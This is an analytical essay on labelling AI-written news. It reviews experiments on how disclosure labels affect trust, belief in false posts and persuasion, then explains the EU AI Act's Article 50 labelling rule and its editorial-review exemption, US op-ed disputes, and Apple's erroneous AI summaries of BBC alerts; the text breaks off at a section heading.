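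Lin and Zhang report the averages as differences from the true posts with a label, after adjusting for topic and participants' backgrounds:

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.209 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.626 | +0.087 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | 0.84 | −0.09 |

The figure of −0.626 is the sum of three reported effects (0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922). The label took 0.2 points off the true posts and added 0.7 to the false ones. Participants told truth from rumour fairly well without the label but could not do so at all with it.

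Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers tend to see AI as objective, so the label makes false posts more credible, but also as cold, so it weakens the explanations in true ones. This account could fit almost any result, because it allows one label to work in opposite directions for different reasons. The evidence is also thin, because the experiment had 433 participants but only four false posts. The label raised belief in the false posts by 0.7 points on average and by about one point on food, so the rise on the other topic must have been well below the average. Something about one or two of the rumours may account for much of the effect. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that they had few posts, and until someone repeats the experiment with more, it is a warning about red banners in one setting rather than a general finding about labels.

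*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample of these experiments. Its 3,861 participants came from a panel drawn at random from British addresses, while most of the other experiments recruited volunteers who take online surveys for money. Each participant read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the scale's range.

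Toff and Simon found no such drop, but the two results are closer than they look. They measured a difference of 0.03 points, or 1% of the range, and with their sample size the true drop could have been as large as 3%.

Wang and colleagues also showed half of their participants a short text beforehand, explaining what generative AI is and that news sites use it. They expected the explanation to increase the label's penalty, but the penalty was 0.16 points smaller among people who had read it (roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for those who hadn't). When they ran the survey in mid-2024, about half of the participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, it may have shrunk since then. The Trusting News survey gives mixed evidence on this. Frequent AI users reacted better to disclosures, but people under 35 reacted worse than older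 people.

Another worry is that labelling some articles makes readers trust the rest too much. Altay and Gilardi tested for this twice and found no sign of it. People believed unlabelled headlines about equally whether or not other headlines had labels. Labels on pictures may have a different effect. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

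### Labels and persuasion

The national newspapers had a higher share of flagged texts in their opinion pages than in their news pages, so it also matters whether a label makes an AI-written argument less convincing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. One group read that the author was an "expert AI model", another that it was a human policy expert, and a third read nothing about the author.

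The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no detectable difference to this effect. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a plausible range of −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed up to about 18% of the messages' effect (1.73 ÷ 9.74) without this experiment detecting it. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were less persuasive than messages with the human label.

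Nearly 95% of the participants who saw the label believed that AI had written the message, so they had not overlooked it. They didn't mind, or at least didn't mind an "expert" AI. No newspaper would describe its software that way, and the flattering word may explain why this label, unlike Altay and Gilardi's, did not lower accuracy ratings either. Wang and colleagues used a plain label, which made their article seem less accurate and slightly reduced interest in basic income, but it too left support for the policy unchanged.

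This result is a failure for anyone hoping that labels will protect voters from propaganda. But the messages Gallegos and colleagues tested were accurate, and if the labels had made people resist them, critics would have said the labels backfired. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether labels weaken false arguments.

### One line or a paragraph

Readers say they want details about how AI is used in news articles. In earlier research by Trusting News, more than 90% said it was important to know whether a person had reviewed the content, and 87% wanted to know why journalists had used AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers respond when they are given such details.

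Forty people recruited around a research campus each read 12 short articles, half on politics and half on lifestyle, in three sessions of four. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a one-line disclosure at the top of each article, and the other group saw a paragraph-long one. ChatGPT had only lightly edited some of the articles and had written the others from a source article. For those it had written, the one-line disclosure was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The longer one listed the AI's tasks, added that "Human editors reviewed the final version prior to publication", mentioned the outlet's principles and gave an address for reporting errors.

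After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. After each session they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions that ended in a subscription | 50% | 44% | 28% |

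Prajod and colleagues found that a one-line disclosure did not reduce trust, while a paragraph-long one reduced it only for lifestyle articles. Fewer people wanted to subscribe when they saw the longer disclosure. Even so, when participants were shown both versions at the end, 22 preferred the paragraph and 11 the single line.

This is a small experiment to base an editorial policy on. The researchers excluded six participants who had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, leaving 34. The reported percentages fit groups of 16 for the single line and 18 for the paragraph. The 28% subscription rate therefore means ten decisions out of 36, and three more subscriptions would have raised it to 36%. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 34. The researchers also told everyone to read the disclosure first, which real readers seldom do with a block of small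 print.

The paragraph and the single line also differed in content. For the lightly edited articles, the line mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the paragraph disclosed more AI use, saying that AI had helped with structure and suggested fact-checks. The paragraph also included a sentence about the outlet's "commitment to transparency and responsible innovation". Any of these differences, including the length, could have put readers off. They may have disliked only the promotional language, so the experiment does not show that they react badly to facts about AI use.

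In the much larger first experiment by Trusting News, by contrast, confidence in the outlet and comfort with the label both rose as the disclosure got longer. The shortest version stated only that AI was used. Longer versions added how it was used, then that a human had reviewed the work, then why AI was used. No version did better than having no label, and the shortest did worst. This is the stronger evidence because the experiment had 3,995 participants, compared with 34 in the other study, although its volunteers read a single story and did not have to decide whether to subscribe to anything.

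Altay and Gilardi's second study suggests why detail might help. Its 3,001 American and British participants assumed that headlines labelled as AI-generated were produced without human involvement. The label had no detectable effect on belief or willingness to share when the researchers explained beforehand that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they said that AI had picked the topic and written everything, the penalty was about the same as with no explanation. A bare label therefore misinforms readers when AI did only part of the work, and a few specific words can correct that. CNET also gave its readers specifics when it said that editors had checked every article, but such details help only if they are true and readers believe them.

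### Timelines, chatbots and readers' own designs

A label need not be a sentence. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, built four kinds of disclosure and tested them on 32 people:

- a short text describing what the AI and the journalist did
- a row of person and robot icons showing who worked on the article in what order
- a timeline of five stages of production, with a symbol where AI took part and details on hovering
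- a chatbot with a menu of questions about how the article was made

Each person saw all four designs on articles that were mostly human work and on articles that ChatGPT had written from a headline. The text design was the least effective at explaining who did what. The chatbot gave the most depth, but people took about two and a half minutes to use it and answer the questions, around 35 seconds longer than with the other designs.

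The row of icons made mostly human articles look more machine-made than they were. The five-stage timeline made AI-written articles look more human than they were, probably because each stage gets the same amount of space. If a person picks the topic and presses "publish" while AI writes every sentence, the person appears at two of the five stages, and a reader who counts symbols will think the two collaborated. Kusters and colleagues warn about such effects. A publisher could use them deliberately, choosing the design that makes its AI use look smallest without stating anything false.

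Prajod (2026) argues in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that newsrooms write disclosures to satisfy their own professional principles but don't test them on readers. A long statement that everyone scrolls past could even become a "dark pattern", a design that misleads people while appearing to serve them, because the outlet looks open and readers learn nothing. Prajod concedes that nobody has tested for this, but six of the 34 people in the campus experiment said that readers would probably skip the long version, and some compared it to accepting cookies on a website.

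Those participants also suggested their own designs, including an "i" button that opens the details, highlighted key words, a statement for the whole outlet, a bar showing the percentage of AI involvement, a seal of responsible use, and a label for articles made without AI. Prajod favours the designs that let readers decide how much to read. The suggestions are reasonable, but the preference for the longer disclosure showed that people do not always predict well what will help them.

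Testing cannot settle what the percentage bar should measure. If AI wrote all the sentences from a reporter's notes, as at Cleveland.com, its share might be 100% by words and 0% by facts, so "30% AI" and "90% AI" would both be defensible labels.

### Whether lower trust means that labels backfire

A good deal of this evidence supports critics of labels. Labels make people trust an honest publisher somewhat less and doubt true headlines as much as false ones. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper about labels on social media, cites studies in which people also engaged less with labelled content, which gives those who post it a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

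One reply is that readers are entitled to know who or what wrote a text, however it affects their trust. The surveys don't establish this by themselves, since people can want things that nobody owes them. The better argument is about honesty. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label wrongly thought that a human had written the message. A publisher that stays silent to avoid losing readers' trust benefits from that mistake.

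This argument doesn't apply to every tool. Newspapers don't disclose their use of spreadsheets or spelling checkers, and this doesn't deceive readers, because they assume nothing about these tools. The duty to disclose is strongest where AI did something that readers assume a person did, such as choosing the facts or writing the sentences. The argument also counts against careless labels, since "AI-generated" misleads readers if it makes them think that no journalist was involved when one wrote the whole article.

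Another reply is that readers may be right to trust labelled articles less. On this point, the experiments are weaker evidence against labels than they seem. Altay and Gilardi gave participants equal numbers of true and false headlines in both the human and the AI versions, and Lin and Zhang attached labels at random. These designs are the correct way to isolate readers' reactions, but they also made the labels unrelated to whether an item was true, so no reader could have used them to tell truth from falsehood.

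Newspapers are not like that if the audit is a guide. It found an error in 41 of 100 AI-labelled articles and 5 of 100 human-labelled ones, where the labels were those of the detector. Suppose that a newspaper prints 100 of each kind and puts a disclosure on all the AI-written ones. Its readers cannot spot errors, and they rate every article at 70 out of 100 for believability, except that the disclosure takes off 4 points, as in the British survey:

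| | Articles | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, labelled | 59 | 66 |
| Accurate, unlabelled | 95 | 70 |
| With an error, labelled | 41 | 66 |
| With an error, unlabelled | 5 | 70 |

The average rating is 68.5 for the accurate articles and 66.4 for those with an error, so discernment is about 2 points. Without labels it would be zero. This small gain comes from the same even-handed doubt that looked useless in the headline experiment.

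Even the size of the drop is not obviously excessive. If each flawed article has two wrong claims out of 20, about 4% of claims are false in the AI-written articles (0.41 × 2 ÷ 20) and 0.5% in the others. A reader would then be about right to believe the labelled articles 4% less, though a rating on a five-point scale isn't a probability and the match with the measured drop is partly luck.

The calculation assumes that the newspaper labels all its AI-written articles. But in one of the audit's checks, all five disclosures were on weather and air-quality reports. If publishers label their safest uses and hide the rest, most of the errors will be in unlabelled articles. The same 4-point drop would then make discernment negative, because readers would doubt the accurate forecast and believe the flawed council report. Voluntary labels can therefore backfire even if complete labelling would help.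 This is a reason to make publishers label consistently, which is partly a matter for the law.

The third reply to the critics is that labels make people check sources, which would be a benefit even if trust fell. The campus experiment gives little support for this. Participants looked up the source of 31% of articles without a disclosure and 46% of those with a paragraph-long one, but the session without disclosures always came first, and participants believed that they had a limited number of tokens for looking up sources. They therefore had a reason to save tokens at the start and spend them towards the end, and eight people said they had spent one because it was the last article. The two groups with disclosures went through the sessions in the same order, so they can be compared fairly, and they differed by only four percentage points.

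Participants also cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. A token revealed only the original publisher's name and headline, so nobody could have used it to catch an error. Labels could plausibly lead readers to find mistakes, but the reader who caught *The New York Times*'s invented quotation by looking for the speech did so when the article had no AI label.

### Which features have evidence behind them

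The clearest finding is that placement affects whether readers notice a disclosure. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80% of participants noticed a disclosure at the foot of the article or in the sidebar. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they hovered over an icon, and only 26% did for translated stories. CNET's original disclosure also appeared on hover.

Trusting News suggests that a disclosure people have to click on could be a "happy medium", since it is there for those who want it and doesn't alarm the others. This might keep trust high, but it would do so by not informing the people who don't click. It makes more sense to hide only the details, as USA Today does by printing "AI-assisted summary" where everyone can see it and putting the explanation behind an icon.

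| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Visible without hovering or clicking | Good: one experiment with 2,008 people and a large difference |
| Says what AI did | Fairly good: two large studies, using different methods |
| Lists the sources | Promising: one experiment, which measured trust but not checking |
| Says that a person reviewed the text | Weak: tested only together with other details |
| Links to an AI policy | Weak: tested only together with well-known outlets |
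| "No AI used" | One large experiment: about as much confidence as with no label |
| Percentage of AI work, seal of responsible use | Guesses: suggestions from a few readers |
| Names the editor who checked the text | Guess: none of these experiments tested it |

The source list deserves more attention than newsrooms have given it. It offset the loss of trust in Toff and Simon's experiment, and readers can check it, which they can't do with a promise of human review. It can also reassure people who never open a link. Peter Vandermeersch's subscribers apparently did not look up the sources he cited, but NRC's reporters were able to because he had named them.

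A few researchers have started to test displays that help readers judge an article's accuracy, rather than telling them how it was made as the features above do. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested a display that shows how well sources support a passage's claims. Without any label, participants rated passages containing hallucinations slightly above true ones, at 6.28 against 5.78. With the display, they rated the true passages well above the false ones, and the display also did better than a simple AI label. However, a misconception can still look well supported if many sources repeat it, which is an important weakness for news.

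A simpler option is for a newspaper to publish its own error rate. It could pick 200 of its AI-drafted articles at random, check every statement in them and print the result under each new AI-drafted article: "AI drafted this report from the council's minutes. We checked 200 such reports this year and found errors in nine." This would be more useful to readers than a promise of responsible innovation. A publisher that found errors in 82 of the 200 would have to decide whether to print that number or stop publishing the reports.

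## The European labelling rule and its exemption for edited text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which includes most news. But a publisher needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers would say they meet both conditions, so readers in Europe may see few new labels.

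### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which offer AI systems under their own names, from deployers, which use such systems in their work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer. A newspaper that builds a chatbot for its readers is a provider as well. Three of the duties in Article 50 affect news:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exception |
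|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | Provider | Standard editing and other minor changes |
| Tell readers that AI generated or altered a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility |

Deployers must also label deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video.

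The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest explanation of these duties. The notice on chatbots is meant to prevent over-reliance and let people "calibrate their trust" in the answers. A provider may leave it out only if there is almost no doubt that the user is talking to a machine. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI".

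The mark that software reads can be a watermark, which in text is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. One common method secretly divides the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into two halves and makes the model choose from the favoured half somewhat more often. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked text might have 130, which would almost never happen by chance. In a text of 20 tokens, the same preference gives 13 instead of 10, and ordinary text reaches 13 about one time in eight. Short texts are therefore hard to mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, puts the current minimum length for basic reliability at 200 tokens.

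The marking duty has no exemption for articles that an editor has reviewed. If a newspaper lightly edits a machine draft and publishes it without a label, the watermark may survive. Providers must also make detectors available to people who come across the text, so a suspicious reader could in principle find out that a machine drafted the article. In practice, the reader might have to try several companies' detectors, and heavy editing would weaken the watermark. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single marking technique yet meets all the Act's requirements.

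A publisher that does need a label must show it by the time a reader first sees the text. The code asks for the letters "AI" where readers will notice them without clicking or hovering, such as above the text or near the headline. CNET's original disclosure, which appeared only on hover, would have failed. A line at the foot of the article would probably fail too, although readers in one large trial noticed such lines well enough. The EU offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified" to the letters, because people in user tests found icons with such a word clearer.

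The code states that the label is meant to tell readers only that AI generated or altered a text, not how trustworthy the text is. This aim is narrower than the one the Commission gives for chatbot notices, and more realistic, since neither kind of notice includes an error rate.

### Dates, fines and the status of the guidance

All three duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That grace period, now over, never applied to chatbot notices or to labels on articles. The European Commission's question-and-answer web page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the extra time as though it covered labels too, so a newspaper that read only that page could have started labelling four months late.

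The labelling rule applies to an article by its publication date. If AI wrote an article in July and a newspaper published it in August, the article needs a label unless it is exempt. An article published in July does not need one.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €30 million for a media group with a turnover of €1 billion, and €60,000 for a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. Garina doubts that anyone can predict how strict the authorities will be, because so many of the Act's terms depend on judging individual cases.

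Six independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since approved it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* (2026). Signing it is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. But companies that don't sign should expect to explain how their own measures compare with the code's, and authorities may ask them for more information.

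In July the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By November the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

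### Which texts count as public information

The labelling duty covers text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read, including subscribers to a paid newspaper. It does not cover private letters or text on a company's internal network. The text must also aim to inform people about something that merits public debate. The European Commission interprets this broadly. Its examples include a storm warning on social media, a company report for investors and a lifestyle article that compares diets for people with a particular disease. Novels and most advertising do not count. Sport is not on the Commission's list of topics, so the report on Milltown's comeback might not need a label even if a language model wrote it and nobody checked it.

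Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they expect people in the EU to read the text. The Commission's example is a deepfake on the open internet. By the same reasoning, an American newspaper whose website is open to Europeans may have to comply, though it is less clear that a small-town newspaper "foresees" readers in the EU.

### The condition of review or editorial control

The Act does not define human review or editorial control, so the Commission's definitions matter a good deal. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. This includes checking the facts and making sure that sources are trustworthy.

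The Commission also lists what does not count towards the exemption: a spelling or grammar check, a review by another AI system, a quick approval without engaging with the content, or an editorial policy that exists only on paper. If these definitions hold up in court, they will set a stricter standard than many newsrooms seem to follow. Quartz's writer, for example, had nine minutes per article, which hardly seems enough time to fact-check one.

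The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change to a text after an editor has approved it. This is sensible for a tool like McClatchy's, which turns published articles into new versions, because an editor's approval of the original doesn't show that the AI summary is accurate. The Commission's example of a text that needs a label is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council. The newspaper can avoid the label by reviewing the summary.

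The word "or" means that editorial control alone might be enough for the exemption, and an editor-in-chief has control over everything a newspaper prints without reading all of it. The Commission counts an AI summary as exempt if it was "subject to editorial control of the respective editor-in-chief", but doesn't explain how closely the editor-in-chief must have looked. A newspaper could argue that the control lies in its procedures and that a junior editor followed them. A regulator could reply that someone still had to check the facts in this particular text. The regulator's reading fits the ban on cursory approval better, but no court has yet had to decide between the two.

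### The condition of editorial responsibility

An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be public and easy to find. Listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough, although placing a label there would not meet the labelling requirement.

Newspapers meet this condition almost automatically because they are already legally responsible for what they print. The condition mostly excludes anonymous websites. It is weaker than it may sound, because the publisher does not have to name the person who checked the article. A newspaper can satisfy it with one line about the publishing company, which will be the same however carefully the article was checked.

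The code of practice describes the two conditions incorrectly. Under the Act, a text is exempt only if it meets both of them. The code, however, defines the texts that need a label as those that meet neither:

| Review or control | Editorial responsibility | Label required by the Act | Within the code's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
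| No | No | Yes | Yes |

A newspaper that publishes unchecked AI articles is in the third row, since it has a responsible publisher but no review. The Act requires it to label the articles, but the code's definition leaves them out. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the conditions are "cumulative" under the guidelines. The code can't override the Act, but the rule is meant for the same newspapers that are most likely to exploit the mistake.

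### The records that publishers must keep

Under the code, established media companies that already follow editorial standards and belong to a system of regulation or self-regulation may rely on the exemption by applying their existing procedures. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes this as an option for media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act, the EU law that protects editorial independence.

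Other signatories, such as a research centre with a blog, must have a written policy that includes:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the procedures and staff that they devote to review

They don't have to document the review of any individual text. Under the code, they "may" record more, such as what the AI did.

There are good reasons to keep the paperwork light. A regulator that could demand notes on every article might learn about a newspaper's confidential sources, and the code states that it must not affect their protection. A small publisher might also spend more time on paperwork than on checking facts. But a regulator who asks whether anyone checked a particular article may then find only a general policy. McClatchy had such a policy when *The Sacramento Bee* published its disputed line about Eric Swalwell. A dated note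 naming the reviewer and listing the statements they checked would take a few minutes and reveal no sources.

### Four texts under the rule

| Text | Label for readers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings report from a template, unreviewed | Probably not | A simple rule-based program is not an AI system |
| Machine draft that an editor has fact-checked | No | It meets both conditions |
| Guest column polished by AI | No | The change is minor, or the newspaper's editing exempts it |
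| Chatbot's answer to one person | No, but the chatbot needs a notice | Nobody has published it |

The template report needs no label, even though no person reads it before publication, because the Act covers only AI systems and the Commission excludes simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules. The Associated Press's earnings software seems to fall under this exclusion, although a template program that used machine learning to choose its angle might not. The same storm warning would therefore need a label if a language model wrote it but not if a template produced it. This distinction makes some sense, because a template cannot hallucinate. But a template can still report an earthquake from 1925 as news, and readers have as much reason to want to know that nobody checked the report.

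The exemption exists for machine drafts that people have edited. An article with errors may still qualify, because the Act requires a review but does not require the review to catch the errors. For CNET's explainers, a regulator would have had to decide whether the editors' checks were cursory or just poorly done.

How the rule applies to the guest column depends largely on what "polished" means. The Commission counts grammar corrections and minor improvements of style as standard editing, but not summarising a text or rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning. These examples come from its explanation of the marking duty, but Garina reads the draft guidelines as leaving ordinary editing outside Article 50 altogether. The treatment of translation is unclear. The Commission lists AI translation as a minor change for the purpose of marking, but it also gives a translation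 reviewed by a person as an example of exempt text, which suggests that an unreviewed one might need a label.

Even a column that AI has heavily rewritten will rarely need a label. A newspaper that has no say in how an outside contributor uses AI is probably not the deployer. The contributor may be the deployer if the column is part of their professional work. But once the newspaper's editors have checked the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility for publication, the text is exempt regardless of who the deployer is.

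A chatbot's answer is not published, because only the person who asked for it can see it. The Commission gives almost the same example, a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. The provider must still tell the user that the answers come from an AI system, and must mark the text. If the user is a reporter who pastes the answer into an article, the labelling duty applies to the newspaper in the usual way.

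So none of the four needs a label on the text itself. The rule mainly affects articles that a language model writes and nobody properly checks.

### For and against the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can argue that who takes responsibility for a text matters more than what tool produced it. Newspaper readers have never known who typed each sentence or how much a sub-editor rewrote. They have relied on the publisher to take responsibility for what it prints. Someone defamed in an article can sue the publisher whether a reporter or a language model wrote the false sentence, and a label would not reduce the damage.

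The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check their articles. Several experiments have found that labels reduce readers' trust, and publishers can avoid the label by checking the facts. If every AI-assisted article needed a label, careful and careless publishers would look the same, and neither would gain from extra checking. I find this the most persuasive argument for the exemption, but it works only if someone can tell whether the checking took place.

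Readers and regulators usually can't tell from the published page whether an editor has properly checked an AI-drafted article. Suppose a newspaper produces 300 such articles a week. Checking each one for 20 minutes would take 100 hours, the work of two and a half people, while glancing at each for two minutes would take ten. Publishing the articles without labels after only a glance would break the rule, but they would look the same as properly checked ones. Any publisher that claims to have checked its articles can therefore, in practice, leave off the label.

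The exemption also means that readers can infer little from a missing label. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europeans have "a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI. She described a broader right than the Act gives them.

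The exemption also changes what a label means. If all publishers did exactly what the rule required, a label on a news article would mean that nobody had properly reviewed the text or that nobody took responsibility for it. That would be a much better guide to accuracy than the fact that AI was involved. But few readers will know about the exemption, and the icon reads only "AI generated". Voluntary labelling makes the label even less informative, because a newspaper that reviews its AI drafts may use the same icon as one that reviews nothing. A newspaper that labels reviewed drafts would do better to add that an editor has checked the text.

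Legal responsibility also protects fewer people than the argument for the exemption implies. It helps people whom an article defames, who have a reason to sue and can prove the harm. Someone who picks the wrong savings account because of an article like CNET's is unlikely to sue the publisher. Such readers depend on the human review, which they have to take on trust under the exemption.

### Older rules about automated stories

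Voluntary labelling, unlike the European rule, began from the idea that readers should know about the software whether or not anyone had reviewed its work. The Associated Press labelled stories published without review, and the *Los Angeles Times* labelled stories that an editor had reviewed. In 2019 Finland's press council, the Council for Mass Media, recommended that news organisations tell their audiences about automated news.

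These norms suited templates because it was easy to tell which stories the software had written. They are harder to apply when a reporter asks a language model to shorten two paragraphs. The European exemption avoids that problem because it depends on what happened to the text after it was generated. So Europe's rule probably doesn't cover the template stories that newsrooms invented these labels for.

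Press councils also lack the power to impose large fines, and a newsroom's own rules bind only the people who work there or write for it. But newsrooms can be much stricter than the law. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT during editing. Crikey's policy evidently banned a use of AI that European law would not require a publisher to disclose.

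### Two columns in August 2026

In August 2026, two financial newspapers made opposite decisions about whether to add a note to AI-assisted opinion columns. The *Financial Times* added its note to the Harvard professor's column, which AI had condensed in breach of the newspaper's code. *The Wall Street Journal* added no note to a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, even after he said he had used AI to write it.

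Druckenmiller's column criticised US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's intervention in the bond market. People on social media soon pointed to phrases that sounded like a chatbot and posted results from AI detectors. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes one line from the column, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." When a reporter from the news outlet NOTUS asked, Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI and compared it to using a calculator for maths problems.

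Paul Gigot, who runs the *Journal*'s editorial page, defended the decision. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) quotes his test for a contribution, which is whether it "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. Gigot added that nobody could doubt the column was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The *Journal*'s newsroom has separate standards, under which a journalist reviews any work with AI input before publication. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some *Journal* staff and their union worried about the precedent, and that Gigot called the critics "media hall monitors".

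Gigot's test is reasonable for the opinion in a column. Readers wanted to know what a famous investor, whom news outlets have called Bessent's mentor, thought of Bessent's policy, and they found out. In a post on X that Nover cited, the Bloomberg podcast host Joe Weisenthal made the related point that prominent people have long put their names to articles their assistants wrote, and few people objected.

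But the test doesn't cover the facts and reasoning in a column. A calculator gives the right answer to the sum someone enters, but a language model may add a figure, or a step in the argument, that the author never had in mind and may not notice. A human assistant can do this too, but can at least explain where the figure came from. Newspapers have long tolerated misleading bylines on ghostwritten work, but that is a weak reason to accept another kind.

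Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Nover that the *Journal* should at least have disclosed the use of AI. It could easily have done so, since Druckenmiller was not embarrassed and Gigot saw nothing wrong. A sentence at the top would have let readers make up their own minds. Disclosure was harder for the *Financial Times*, which had to admit in its note that a contributor had broken its rules.

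European law would probably have treated the two newspapers alike. Condensing a text and writing one both count as substantial changes under the guidelines, but either column would be exempt if the newspaper's editors had checked its substance. Readers of the *Financial Times* knew what AI had done because of the newspaper's own code.

Most American opinion editors seem closer to the *Financial Times*. Abu-Fadel reports that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted 24 newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept a column written by AI. Those who didn't reply may be less strict. A ban is also hard to enforce, as the audit of national opinion pages suggests, and it gives an honest contributor who has used AI a reason to keep quiet, when they could have complied with a disclosure rule by saying so.

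### Requiring both a label and a review

A New York bill, the FAIR News Act, would as introduced require news organisations both to label articles that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person review them before publication. Under the European rule, a review removes the need for a label.

The New York approach would give readers more information, because a newspaper could not remove the label by claiming to have checked the text. It would also remove the reward for checking and rely instead on a legal duty to check, and a regulator would find compliance just as hard to verify. The word "substantially" would lead to the same arguments as the Commission's line between polishing and rewriting. A government that decides whether an editor has reviewed an article properly also comes close to supervising the press, and American courts are likely to be more suspicious of that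 than European ones. A duty to label raises a similar objection, since it compels a newspaper to print something, but a regulator could enforce it without judging how well the editor had reviewed the article.

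## AI assistants that answer questions about the news

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini usually searches the web, then writes its answer on the spot. No editor reads the answer first because only one person sees it, and European law treats it as unpublished for the same reason.

In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, the share of respondents who use chatbots for news rose three percentage points in a year to 10%, and it was 16% among those under 35 (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). Most users seem to read only the answer, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026).

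### False alerts under the BBC's name

In late 2024 Apple began using a language model to condense notifications on newer iPhones, so that several alerts from one app became a single line. An early error came in December, when the software turned a group of BBC News alerts into a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was facing a murder charge over the killing of an American health insurance executive, had not shot himself. The rest of the line, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

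The BBC complained to Apple. In January 2025 another summary of BBC alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before he played in the final. Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when its software had written the text. About ten days later it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. Apple restored news summaries in September 2025 with a new version of the iPhone's software. Users now choose whether to have them, and see a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information.

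Apple's software wrote the Mangione line, but the BBC's name and logo appeared beside it as the source. The BBC had not seen the line and could not withdraw it, yet it risked losing readers' trust. Apple's first remedy would have told readers who wrote the line without correcting it. The later warning is more useful, but readers can follow its advice only by opening the article, which they use summaries to avoid.

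### What 22 broadcasters found

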